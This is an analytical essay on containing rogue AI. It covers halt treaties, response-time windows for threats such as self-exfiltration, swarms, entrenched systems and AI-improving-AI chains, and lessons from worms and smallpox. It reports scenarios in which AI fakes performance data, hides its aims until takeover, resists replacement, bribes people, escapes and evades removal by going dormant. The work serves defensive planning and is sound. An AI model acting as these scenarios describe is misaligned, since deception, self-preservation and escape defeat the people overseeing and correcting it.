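The best reason to accept these requirements is that prevention can work even against a system that would leave no time to respond. Scher and colleagues write that the creation of superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gets credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them. A treaty on superintelligence would be worthless if the first such failure killed everybody, though it could still have been useful before then if the delay gave researchers time to learn how to make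 such systems safe.

#### Cost

A halt would give up any benefits of more capable AI, and it might last for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that existing models would stay in use, with exemptions for things like self-driving cars, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the loss. This argument is persuasive if the risk is close to 10 per cent and the agreement would remove most of it. People who think the risk is tiny, or that the agreement would soon collapse, have good reason to reject the agreement.

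#### Concentrated power

The agreement would have governments track researchers and gather the world's AI hardware in monitored places, with two countries holding a veto. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is far more likely than the agreement to lead to authoritarian rule, because building an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. Two of them were less sure six months earlier, when Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rated the risk of a permanent bad regime as medium both under a halt and under continued light regulation. Shared control and narrow legal powers would help, but a halt clearly creates tools that a government could abuse.

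#### Leaks

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers may already have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Developers could also train a model across many small sites, or find more efficient methods. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the 60-fold rate, a training run that now takes two years on 16 chips would take 12 days a year later.

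The main reply is that few people can advance AI research. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, so a government would struggle to recruit a team in secret. This argument holds only while AI research needs people. Barnett accepts that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

MIRI's team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could still deter and detect dangerous AI development in countries that refuse to join. This is plausible today because the supply chain is so concentrated, but it would become less plausible if more countries learned to make advanced chips.

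#### Political feasibility

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement argues that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or near miss. It proposes starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information and giving notice of large training runs.

Attitudes have since shifted somewhat. Concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though that is a much weaker position than supporting air strikes on data centres.

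The U.S. and Chinese governments wouldn't need to trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a workable pact could rest on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Both governments would still have to accept the terms, and *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) warns that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. MIRI's draft may have this problem, since each country would keep its existing models and neither could train much better ones.

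Waiting for a crisis to change minds is also risky, because prevention would then depend on an early failure that people survive. The argument for prevention is strongest in the cases where people might not survive such a failure. Barnett adds that governments may lose the ability to impose a halt without any clear sign beforehand, so he recommends tracking chips now, while the decision to halt is still open.

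### How far an untried design can be trusted

No government has tried anything like the full agreement. Working it out on paper is still useful because people can check that the limits on chips and training fit together, and can find weaknesses, such as the veto over inspections, before anyone relies on the agreement.

Several parts of prevention have good precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But verifying limits on AI would be harder than counting missiles, because the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work.

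Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the tools that various plans to halt AI would need. Inspecting data centres and tracking chip shipments face no technical obstacle. Chips that securely report their location or restrict their own use got the lowest grade, which means no working prototype exists. MIRI's draft would therefore start with on-site inspectors.

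Later studies fill in some details but leave out much of the politics. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only the technical feasibility of verification, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check compliance with a research ban without deciding which research to ban.

None of this work can establish how often somebody would get past the controls, which is the most important number in the calculation. Governments could begin to measure that rate before signing any agreement, for example by having one team hide a cluster of chips and another try to find it.

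## Which threats leave time to respond

No set of controls is guaranteed to stop every threat, so it matters how long defenders would have to respond to those that get through. Some threats would leave them months, while others would leave no time, however well prepared they were.

### The timing condition

In the late 1990s, the security consultant Winn Schwartau proposed measuring security in units of time. Under his rule, P > D + R, protection is good enough if it holds out longer than defenders need to detect and respond to an attack. In his example, robbers raid a jewellery shop with no real protection. The alarm goes off within a second and the police arrive two minutes later, so robbers who need less than 121 seconds get away.

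For a rogue AI it is worth splitting the response in two, because deciding what to do may take much longer than doing it. A response works only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < response window.

Response time starts at the first detectable sign of a threat. The detection stage lasts until somebody understands what the sign means, the decision stage until somebody with authority orders a response, and the action stage until the response takes effect.

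Suppose an agent starts copying its weights out of a company's data centre on a Friday evening, and needs 72 hours to set up working copies where nobody can remove them. An analyst recognises the unauthorised transfer after 6 hours. The head of security already has permission to act and takes 2 hours to decide, and the cloud companies take another 4 to close the agent's accounts. The total is 12 hours, so the response succeeds. The outcome depends on how quickly the transfer is detected, because if nobody had read the alert until Monday afternoon, 70 hours after the copying began, the total would have been 76 hours and the response would have failed.

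Now suppose the agent has rented its servers abroad, from a company that won't act without a government order. Detection still takes 6 hours and action 4, but officials in two countries spend five days arguing about who may give the order. The response takes 130 hours in total and fails. The decision alone takes 120 of those hours, so better monitoring would not have helped, but an agreement made in advance might have.

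The average decision time can hide this kind of failure. If a decision takes 6 hours nine times out of ten and ten days the tenth time, the average is about 29 hours. That is well within a 72-hour window, but the response would still fail one time in ten.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a person overseeing an AI system has real control only with good enough information, enough time to think, permission to intervene and a practical way to change the outcome. An overseer without the information may never detect a problem, and one without the permission or the practical means may never reach a decision or carry it out. A company can therefore have a named person in charge of oversight and still fail the timing condition.

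### How Gruetzemacher sorts the threats

In a 2026 taxonomy, Gruetzemacher first separates cases where regaining control is impossible from those where it is extremely costly. He then divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI intentionally works against human control, and accidental ones, in which humans lose control without any system trying to take it.

He sorts adversarial cases by how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. For accidental cases he replaces capability with speed, meaning how fast events unfold and how tightly the systems involved depend on one another. This gives eight types:

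| | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, less capable | Nuisance rogue | Swarm of self-replicating agents |
| Adversarial, highly capable | Self-exfiltration window | Entrenched rogue AI |
| Accidental, slow | Minor lapse of oversight | Slow capture |
| Accidental, fast | Cascade event | Emergent autonomous dynamics |

Gruetzemacher separates adversaries from accidents because they call for different responses. An accident usually stops once somebody breaks the connection between the systems, so an automatic circuit breaker can halt it and reset soon afterwards. An adversary adapts, so authorities have to escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

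This makes sense if responders know which kind of case they face, but they may not know early on. A circuit breaker that resets after an hour would put a hidden adversary back online. Gruetzemacher accepts that telling the two kinds apart during detection is very important, but leaves the problem to later work.

He says slow capture happens over years and gives no other durations, but his categories have implications for timing. A more capable system will probably leave less time to respond. Entrenchment slows the response, because defenders have more machines to find and more to lose by switching them off. Four other threats don't fit neatly into one of his categories: a system still inside its developer's organization, one that behaves well until it can win, one that uses a single irreversible weapon, and a fast chain of AI improving AI.

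The estimates below of how much time there would be to respond are judgements based on what each kind of system would need to do before people could no longer stop it. Any of them could be badly wrong.

### Systems already on the loose

#### A weak system that resists shutdown

Gruetzemacher's nuisance rogue may try to preserve itself, but it lacks the ability or the access to be hard to contain. The first sign is likely to be an attempt to preserve itself, such as a program that restarts after its operator has stopped it. Defenders probably have days or longer to respond, because the system can't do much in that time. They lose that time if somebody gives the system wider access or connects it to a better model.

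Such a system can do harm even if it is stopped in time. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent in a single data centre that spreads malware through several previously unknown security flaws. Its operators find and terminate it without affecting wider infrastructure, but the malware has already done a lot of damage.

#### A capable system just after escape

The self-exfiltration window is the period when a capable system runs independently of its developer but has no backup copies in safe places. It still depends on computers and networks that defenders can identify. They might first notice a very large outgoing transfer or an unexplained new cloud customer. The window probably lasts between a few hours and a few weeks, and it ends once enough copies are running on machines whose owners can't or won't remove them.

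Noticing a rogue system may not be enough to stop it. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose successive models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, take over more and more of its research. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) is a variant in which copies of Agent-2 rent their own servers. A cloud provider spots several accounts paying in cryptocurrency for enormous workloads and realises that the customer may be an AI. If the provider reported it, the authorities would probably confiscate the machines without compensation. Instead, somebody at the provider extracts the weights and sells access to them on the dark web.

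Detecting a rogue AI system may not leave time to respond if the person who detects it has no reason to tell anyone who could act. Governments could reduce this risk fairly cheaply by promising in advance to compensate companies that report such systems.

#### A large population of modest copies

A swarm consists of many copies of a rogue AI spread over cloud servers and household devices. None of the copies is very sophisticated, but they are hard to eradicate because they are in so many places and keep replicating. Defenders would probably notice them quite early from their fraud, hacking and suspicious purchases of compute.

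In Ånestrand's scenario, the swarm begins when a developer publishes the weights of a capable model. There are about 100,000 rogue copies within a few months and, five months later, about a million. Of these, 70 per cent just try to earn money and 3 per cent have destructive goals. Governments go after the most harmful copies first. They could remove the rest only by shutting down most data centres, which would be too disruptive. In a comment on the *AI 2027* variant, Ånestrand adds that the population could reach a few million at most, because each copy of such a large model needs so much hardware.

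Defenders might have months to contain a swarm like this, but they might never eradicate it. Removing the copies may gradually become more expensive until nobody is willing to pay for it. Defenders could have much less time if the swarm gets a better model. In the scenario, copies of the stolen Agent-2 quickly replace most of the weaker ones, and there is already a black market for hiring rogue AIs. A swarm that people have learned to live with could therefore become much more dangerous within weeks.

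#### A capable system entrenched in infrastructure

Gruetzemacher's worst adversarial case is a sophisticated AI system that has prepared for attempts to contain it and may control money or physical property. If it has hidden well, the first obvious sign might be that administrators can no longer log in to their own systems. By then, only drastic options remain. Defenders might have weeks or months to try them before the AI no longer needs anything that people can cut off, or they might have no time at all.

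Apollo Research's review of published scenarios includes one by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux in which a security AI spreads through American banks, hospitals and ports, treats human delays as a risk, and locks out the staff. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow because the AI has embedded itself in backups and in firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine. Apollo estimated the cost at roughly $13 trillion, with a range of $1.3 trillion to $25 trillion, by scaling up the damage from two hurricanes to the whole country.

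Deciding whether to act is likely to be the slowest part of the response here, because the measures that would work might also cause a disaster. Defenders would do much better to act before there is anything to detect. Apollo Research uses the term "state of vulnerability" for the stage at which a system has enough ability and access that a malfunction would be enough to cause a loss of control. Taking away access at that stage might inconvenience a company, whereas doing so later could mean closing hospitals and ports.

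### Systems still inside their developer

#### Before any escape

A developer's staff are best placed to respond, because the developer owns the machines and they can switch them off without asking anyone. Gruetzemacher thinks that without major new regulation, developers are the only ones likely to stop an adversarial system before authorities have to restrict wider infrastructure. The first sign might be altered logs or computing jobs that nobody authorised. Defenders could have days or months to respond while the system depends on the developer's hardware and has not copied its weights elsewhere. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started from inside their developer's systems.

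However, a system in this position may be able to influence what its overseers see. In a scenario by Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen that Apollo reviewed, an AI takes over the data centre where it is being trained and fakes its performance figures while it looks for a way to escape. In another, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, the AI keeps doing its assigned work while illicit copies of it steal billions of dollars and use the money to bribe people into approving the original's changes to software. The developer could switch off the original and wrongly believe the problem was over.

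#### A system that behaves well until it can win

If an AI system hides its aims successfully, the first sign may be the takeover itself. Defenders would then have a few hours at most to respond. They would need a way to detect the system's aims, because neither faster decisions nor closer monitoring of its behaviour would help much.

There may be more time to respond if the prospect of being replaced makes the system act early, as Ord suggested and Gruetzemacher also considers plausible. In Ånestrand's variant of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 escapes in October 2027 after realising that OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer model. The AI Futures Project's variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, likewise assumes that Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight".

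If this is right, developers know in advance when one of the most dangerous moments will come, because they choose when to replace a model. They could tighten security around the weights and add monitoring before the model can learn about the plan. A replacement without incident would not prove that the model was loyal, though, since it might expect its successor to share its aims.

#### A fast chain of AI improving AI

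In this scenario, each generation of AI helps develop the next, and the first sign would be major improvements arriving closer and closer together. Sienicki and Sienicki call the danger "control lag", which arises when a system changes faster than people can assess the changes and adapt their safeguards. For example, if a new version arrives every four weeks and a proper assessment takes six, then after 24 weeks the safety team has assessed only four of the six new versions. If new versions then arrive every two weeks, the team falls behind much faster.

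Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a lag doesn't necessarily mean safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may cover the new version, and a developer can postpone using it. Experiments, chip production and budgets may also slow the process. Defenders might have weeks or months to respond, and longer if the developer pauses. They run out of time when a new version can escape or deceive its testers before they have finished examining the previous one. A developer that fears losing to a competitor may be reluctant to pause, so the decision could again take longer than any other step.

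### A single irreversible weapon

Apollo's playbook distinguishes between stopping an AI from doing further harm and interrupting the harm it has already started. Switching off an AI that is running a hacking campaign may do both. But if the AI has released a virus, switching it off won't help the people already infected.

In a scenario that Apollo took from a 2025 paper led by Yoshua Bengio, an AI prepares a lethal virus in secret and releases it. Friendly superintelligent AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but with clinical trials and manufacturing, developing and producing it would still take months or years, and the hostile AI could release more viruses in the meantime.

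One ending of *AI 2027* leaves even less time. The AI releases a dozen pathogens that silently infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. Nobody could respond after the spray, but the pathogens need time to spread before it. During that time, routine genetic testing of patients or sewage might detect them if laboratories were looking for unfamiliar organisms.

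Defenders can prevent an attack with weapons like these only before release. Suspicious orders for DNA or laboratory equipment might be the first sign, and defenders would perhaps have weeks or months to respond. In Ånestrand's variant, terrorists with a stolen model still need several months to develop a new pathogen, because they have poor equipment and experiments take time. After release, defenders can only limit the number of deaths, and their success depends mostly on how well they have prepared for pandemics in general.

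### Failures without an adversary

#### A cascade among many AIs

Gruetzemacher compares a cascade event to a flash crash, in which automated trading drives prices down before anyone can work out why. In a cascade event, many AI systems react to one another in a loop and produce a result that is not the goal of any of them. The first sign would be a measurement, such as a price or a power grid's frequency, moving outside its normal range. The time to respond could last from seconds to hours, and it ends when the failure causes lasting damage or spreads to systems that nobody can disconnect.

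When a threat moves too fast for people to meet, they can decide beforehand how to respond. Stock exchanges automatically stop trading when prices fall too far, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safe limits. This cuts the time needed to decide to almost zero, but it can cause occasional false alarms. Gruetzemacher adds that a circuit breaker should leave systems disconnected if the breaker fails.

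A circuit breaker works only on the systems it covers. In another scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, a military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones to jam communications. China responds with its own AI-directed systems, and skirmishes become common. Each country could switch off only its own systems, and disarming first might look like surrender. If the AI systems are also deeply embedded in infrastructure, their combined behaviour could resemble a deliberate attack. Gruetzemacher calls this emergent autonomous dynamics.

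#### Slow dependence that nobody can undo

In what Gruetzemacher calls slow capture, people rely on AI in more and more areas, lose the skills to do without it and gradually stop supervising it properly. This probably takes years, so it leaves more time than any other threat. But Apollo describes loss of control as a potentially "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when anyone lost control. In one of its scenarios, by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, an AI email assistant slowly makes people more anxious and distrustful, and it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern.

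People may also notice the problem without deciding what to do about it. Critch and Russell also describe an automated network of companies that people can stop only by agreeing when and how to shut it down physically. Even in the best case, where they agree, decades of economic disruption follow. The longer they wait, the worse a shutdown would be, so they always have a reason to put it off.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, who may still have the right to overrule the system and the ability to replace it. The time to respond runs out when people have no realistic way to regain control. An organisation could check whether it can still manage without AI by occasionally running an important service without it for a day. If staff can no longer cope, that is a much clearer warning than a general sense of dependence.

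### Whether resilience can reopen the window

Gruetzemacher's most hopeful claim is that resilience can move a scenario from "impossible" to "extremely costly". It might do so by lengthening the window for a response or by shortening the time a response takes. Requiring human authorisation for robots would lengthen the window, because a rogue AI would take longer to become independent of people. Food stockpiles would help leaders decide sooner, because they would have less to fear from shutting down infrastructure.

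One argument is that defenders don't need to outsmart a superintelligence if their safeguards rest on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around. Defenders would list the conditions needed to keep recovery possible, then protect each one. This would remove the attacks that are certain to work, leaving the AI with riskier methods such as persuading people, which might fail or expose it.

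The idea is most convincing for systems that need robots, electricity or laboratory equipment, but it has some serious gaps. The list of conditions has to be complete, and Gruetzemacher says compiling it would probably be a continuous job for large groups of experts. It isn't clear which organisation could do this work. Many of the measures would also have limited effect unless most countries adopted them.

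Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and argues that a response should still work even when both are poor. That is plausible for automatic circuit breakers. But he also says that the most drastic measures require extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and concedes that such confidence may not come quickly. If gaining it takes longer than the time available to respond, stopping the AI remains impossible in practice, even if the equipment to do so is in place and working.

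### What the published scenarios tell us about time

Apollo's review is the broadest attempt to collect scenarios. Apollo searched 130 works for accounts that explained in some detail how an outcome would come about, and kept the 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these were specific enough for Apollo to estimate the economic damage.

Apollo sorts events into three degrees. "Deviation" is easily contained harm below about $1.4 billion, and none of the 12 scenarios is that mild. Eight are "bounded", meaning people could eventually contain them, though perhaps with severe losses. The other four are "strict" and end in human extinction. "Bounded" and "strict" roughly match Gruetzemacher's "extremely costly" and "impossible", except that his "impossible" cases also include futures in which people survive but never regain control.

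The eight bounded scenarios reflect what people have chosen to write about, and Apollo doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so they aren't evidence that two thirds of real cases would be recoverable. The filter also favours outcomes whose damage is easy to quantify. Apollo acknowledges that extinction is one of the easiest, because it destroys everything.

The review also has little information about time. Apollo wanted to rate each scenario on severity and on persistence, or how hard the harm would be to interrupt, but it found persistence too difficult to estimate separately and used the same economic figure for both. As a result, a disaster that is over in a day gets the same severity and persistence scores on the chart as an equally expensive one that lasts for years.

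The variants of *AI 2027* are better at showing how one threat leads to another. In Ånestrand's version, trouble with weaker rogue AIs makes governments more willing to cooperate long before the dangerous escape. They start monitoring compute and require cloud companies to check their customers' identities. Agent-4 escapes anyway and begins to develop Agent-5. The United States and China respond by jointly building an aligned superintelligence and secure new hardware, but they negotiate a settlement that gives Agent-5 territory in space rather than defeating it.

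The AI Futures Project's variant changes how Agent-4 reacts to the threat of replacement. It also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the US government reacts somewhat more competently and that AI is more persuasive, but it deliberately keeps the original timeline. Neither variant is independent evidence about how fast events would move, because each assumes a pace from the start.

Ånestrand's scenario has about 100,000 rogue copies operating by November 2026, but no one had found a population near that size by early December. This counts against the scenario's timing more than its logic, since the same events could follow if the necessary abilities arrive later.

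### The windows compared

The incidents of 2026 provide real detection delays for some of the threats in this table, but not for most. The table's response windows are still judgements, and their ranges are wide because nobody has observed most of these situations.

| Scenario | First sign | Likely window | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system that resists shutdown | A program that restarts after its operator stops it | Days or longer | Whether somebody gives it more access |
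| Capable system just after escape | Large outgoing transfer or unexplained cloud customer | Hours to weeks | How soon it finds a host that won't remove it |
| Large population of modest copies | Fraud, hacking and suspicious purchases of compute | Months to contain; eradication may be impossible | Whether a better model replaces the existing copies |
| Capable system entrenched in infrastructure | Administrators locked out of their own systems | Weeks or months for drastic measures, or none | Whether leaders would accept the cost |
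| System still inside its developer | Altered logs or unauthorised computing jobs | Days to months | Whether it can falsify what staff see |
| System that behaves well until it can win | Possibly the takeover itself | None to a few hours; longer if it acts too soon | Whether anyone can detect its aims |
| Single irreversible weapon | Suspicious orders for DNA or equipment | Weeks or months before release; none to prevent the attack afterwards | Whether anyone recognises the preparations |
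| Fast chain of AI improving AI | Shorter gaps between major improvements | Weeks to months | Whether the developer would pause |
| Cascade among many interacting AIs | Prices or other measurements outside their normal range | Seconds to hours | Whether circuit breakers cover every system involved |
| Slow dependence | Staff who can't run a service without AI | Years | When the dependence becomes permanent |

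## What epidemics and computer worms teach about stopping replicating AI

Nobody has yet had to remove a large population of rogue AI copies. But doctors have fought contagious diseases for centuries, and since 1988 computer administrators have fought worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. The same simple arithmetic applies to diseases, worms and AIs that copy themselves.

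### The arithmetic of copying and removal

Suppose that each running copy makes new copies at an average rate b, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate d. A population of N copies then gains bN copies a day and loses dN. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t).

The average copy lasts 1/d days and makes b new copies on each of them, so the reproduction number is

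R = b/d.

R tells defenders whether the population is growing, while b − d tells them how fast.

If each copy makes one new copy every 10 days and survives for 20 days, then b = 0.1, d = 0.05 and R = 2. The population grows by about 5 per cent a day and doubles in ln 2/0.05, or about 14 days. If cloud companies then get better at spotting copies and cut their average life to 8 days, the removal rate rises to 0.125 and R falls to 0.8, so the population shrinks by about 2.5 per cent a day. A population of 10,000 copies would still take ln 10,000/0.025, or about 368 days, to fall to one.

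In this example, containment begins on the day removal improves, but eradication takes another year, and defenders have to keep up the effort throughout. If they returned to their earlier practices after six months, the roughly 100 remaining copies would grow back to 10,000 in about three months.

Defenders can shorten the clean-up by removing copies faster or by preventing new ones, and the best results come from doing both.

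| Response | New copy every | Average life | R | What happens to 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak removal | 10 days | 20 days | 2 | They double every 14 days |
| Better removal | 10 days | 8 days | 0.8 | One is left after about a year |
| Better removal and no new copies | Never | 8 days | 0 | One is left after about 74 days |
| Very fast removal | 10 days | 2.5 days | 0.25 | One is left after about a month |

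In this model, waiting two weeks to start doubles the population but adds only four weeks to the clean-up at R = 0.8. The main danger of delay is that the copies do more harm, or reach a position from which nobody can remove them.

When there are very few copies, chance can end the spread even if conditions favour growth, as *Agent-based Monte Carlo simulations for reaction-diffusion models, population dynamics, and epidemic spreading* (2025) notes for epidemics. The standard epidemic model uses the same ratio of infection to recovery. With R = 2 and constant rates, a single escaped copy has a 50 per cent chance of leaving no surviving descendants, but for ten copies the chance is only about one in 1,000. Catching the first few copies therefore does far more to stop the spread than catching the same number later.

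### How fast worms spread and how slowly people removed them

The Code Red worm attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that the company had patched on 26 June 2001. According to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002), the worm appeared on 12 July but spread slowly, because every infected machine tried the same list of internet addresses. On 19 July, a version that tried random addresses infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but an unpatched machine could be reinfected as soon as it went back online. Some machines were infected while their owners were installing the patch.

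Code Red's author programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and start again on the 1st. When it resumed on 1 August, it reached about 275,000 addresses by midnight. The outbreak was less than a quarter smaller than it had been before the 12-day pause.

Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, was much faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reported in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached over 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Microsoft had released a fix for this flaw too, about six months earlier. The program was only 376 bytes long, so it fitted into a single network message, and an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed without waiting for replies.

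Many networks began blocking Slammer within an hour. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, reports that this relieved congestion but did nothing to limit the spread. Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a channel that carried little important traffic. If it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have done more damage than the worm. Defenders would have the same problem with a rogue AI that communicated through ordinary web services.

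#### How good a quarantine has to be

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines, to find out what an automatic defence would need. It compared blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from each machine known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks any message that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. The aim was to keep infections to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, with 95 per cent certainty.

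Even if every machine on the internet took part, defenders had to blacklist each infected machine within 20 minutes or start filtering out the worm's content within two hours. About one internet address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine trying 10 addresses a second needed about 20 minutes to find a new victim. Blocking it sooner kept R, the average number of other machines it infected, below 1. Content filtering allows more time because defenders can block every copy once they have captured a single sample.

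Faster worms left very little time to respond. To keep infections to even 10 per cent against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, blacklisting had to react within 3 minutes and filtering within 18.

The results also depended heavily on who filtered the traffic. When the 40 best-connected networks did so, most of them large internet providers, the Code Red-like worm infected less than 5 per cent of vulnerable machines. It infected more than 25 per cent when customers filtered traffic at the edge of three quarters of all networks. But even the top 100 providers could not keep the faster worm below 18 per cent, however quickly they reacted. They covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the remaining 0.3 per cent.

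The large cloud companies might play a similar role against a rogue AI. Persuading a few of them to cooperate could achieve more than recruiting thousands of small firms, but the AI's copies could still persist on a few hosts that refused.

#### What remained of Conficker

Conficker began spreading in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. Each day, infected machines checked 250 new web addresses for instructions, and the worm's creators needed to register only one of them to take control. A coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, tried to register or block every address first. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could pass updates directly between infected machines. In March 2009, the group made two small mistakes that let the creators update part of the network, but it mostly kept them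 out, and the creators eventually abandoned the network.

The containment succeeded, but cleaning the machines went much worse. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. In the median country, infections fell by 37 per cent a year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on how quickly infections declined. In many countries, the Conficker worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

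People had little reason to hurry to remove Conficker, since no one controlled the worm anymore and it seemed harmless. They would probably try harder to remove an AI that was stealing from banks, but a hidden, inactive copy might get as little attention as Conficker did.

Conficker was also easier to contain than a rogue AI might be, because the infected machines needed instructions from the worm's creators. Each copy of a rogue AI could make its own decisions, so defenders might have no central point to shut down unless the copies all depended on the same thing, such as a paid account with the AI's developer.

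### How people eradicated smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign in 1967, the disease still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

The campaign first relied on mass vaccination. If each patient would otherwise infect five people, R falls below 1 only when more than four fifths of the population is immune. That was hard to achieve in crowded cities and remote villages. In late 1966, a team in eastern Nigeria led by the American doctor William Foege ran short of vaccine. Instead of trying to vaccinate everyone, they searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one. The outbreaks stopped even though much of the population was still unvaccinated, and the worldwide campaign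 came to rely on the same method.

This worked because smallpox had several weaknesses. Almost everyone who caught it developed an unmistakable rash, so searchers could find cases by showing people a picture. Patients seldom infected others before they felt ill. The virus had no animal host, and people who recovered did not carry it. The vaccine was cheap, survived hot weather and gave long protection after one dose. It could also protect someone who had caught the virus a few days earlier.

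Polio is much harder to find. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread through a town before anyone notices. Health workers therefore test sewage for it instead of only waiting for patients. The global campaign against polio began in 1988 and aimed to eradicate the disease by 2000. It has reduced cases by more than 99 per cent, but the wild virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. Yellow fever would survive even if every person were immune, because it also infects monkeys.

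A rogue AI would meet few of the conditions that made eradicating smallpox possible. A copy that steals or attacks may be easy to notice, but one that does legal work under a false name may not be. The weights could survive on any disk or backup, much as yellow fever survives in monkeys. Deleting a copy stops it immediately but doesn't protect the machine against the next one. Fixing a security flaw is more like vaccination, though it blocks only one way in.

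Smallpox, though eradicated, still exists in two high-security laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory. If a model went rogue, its developer might want to keep the weights for study, and keeping them would carry a similar risk of escape.

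### Where the comparison breaks down

#### Large files and scarce chips

The size of AI models is the defenders' biggest advantage. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, more than two billion times as much as Slammer. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes over two hours, and the receiving machine usually needs several expensive AI chips to run it. The number of copies could not double every few seconds, and they would run out of suitable machines much sooner than a worm would. As free machines became scarce, b would fall and growth would slow even if defenders did nothing.

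This advantage may shrink as smaller models improve. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) warns that containment will become much harder once replication works on cheap, widely available hardware.

#### Buying resources

An AI with money can spread by renting servers from willing companies, which a virus can't do. Fixing security flaws doesn't prevent this, so defenders would need identity checks and control over payments.

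Rogue copies are also vulnerable because they need money. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $12,000 a month, and a copy that can't earn or steal that much gets switched off for non-payment. Like content filtering, freezing the accounts that pay for many copies could stop many at once, including copies that nobody has found.

#### Adapting on purpose

Viruses change by chance and worms change when their authors rewrite them, but a capable AI could study how defenders found other copies and avoid the same mistakes. *Internet Quarantine* briefly considers a worm that alters its code so often that each infected machine needs its own filter. Filtering would then work no better than blacklisting infected machines, and defenders would have to react to a worm like Code Red within 20 minutes instead of two hours.

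The total number of copies can fall while a hard-to-remove group grows, even if no copy deliberately adapts. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 copies in the earlier example run on well-monitored clouds and last 8 days, while 1,000 run with careless hosts and last 20 days. All make a new copy every 10 days, and new copies use the same kind of host as their parents. The average R is 0.92, and the total falls for about three weeks, to about 8,200, so an official who watched only the total would think containment was working. But the second group is doubling every 14 days. By day 38 the total is above 10,000 again, and most of the copies are now the hard ones to remove.

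#### Lying dormant

A switched-off copy uses no chips or electricity and sends no messages, so it can stay dormant almost indefinitely. The Code Red worm returned on 1 August because of a fixed schedule, but a rogue AI could choose when to return, as in Gruetzemacher's scenario.

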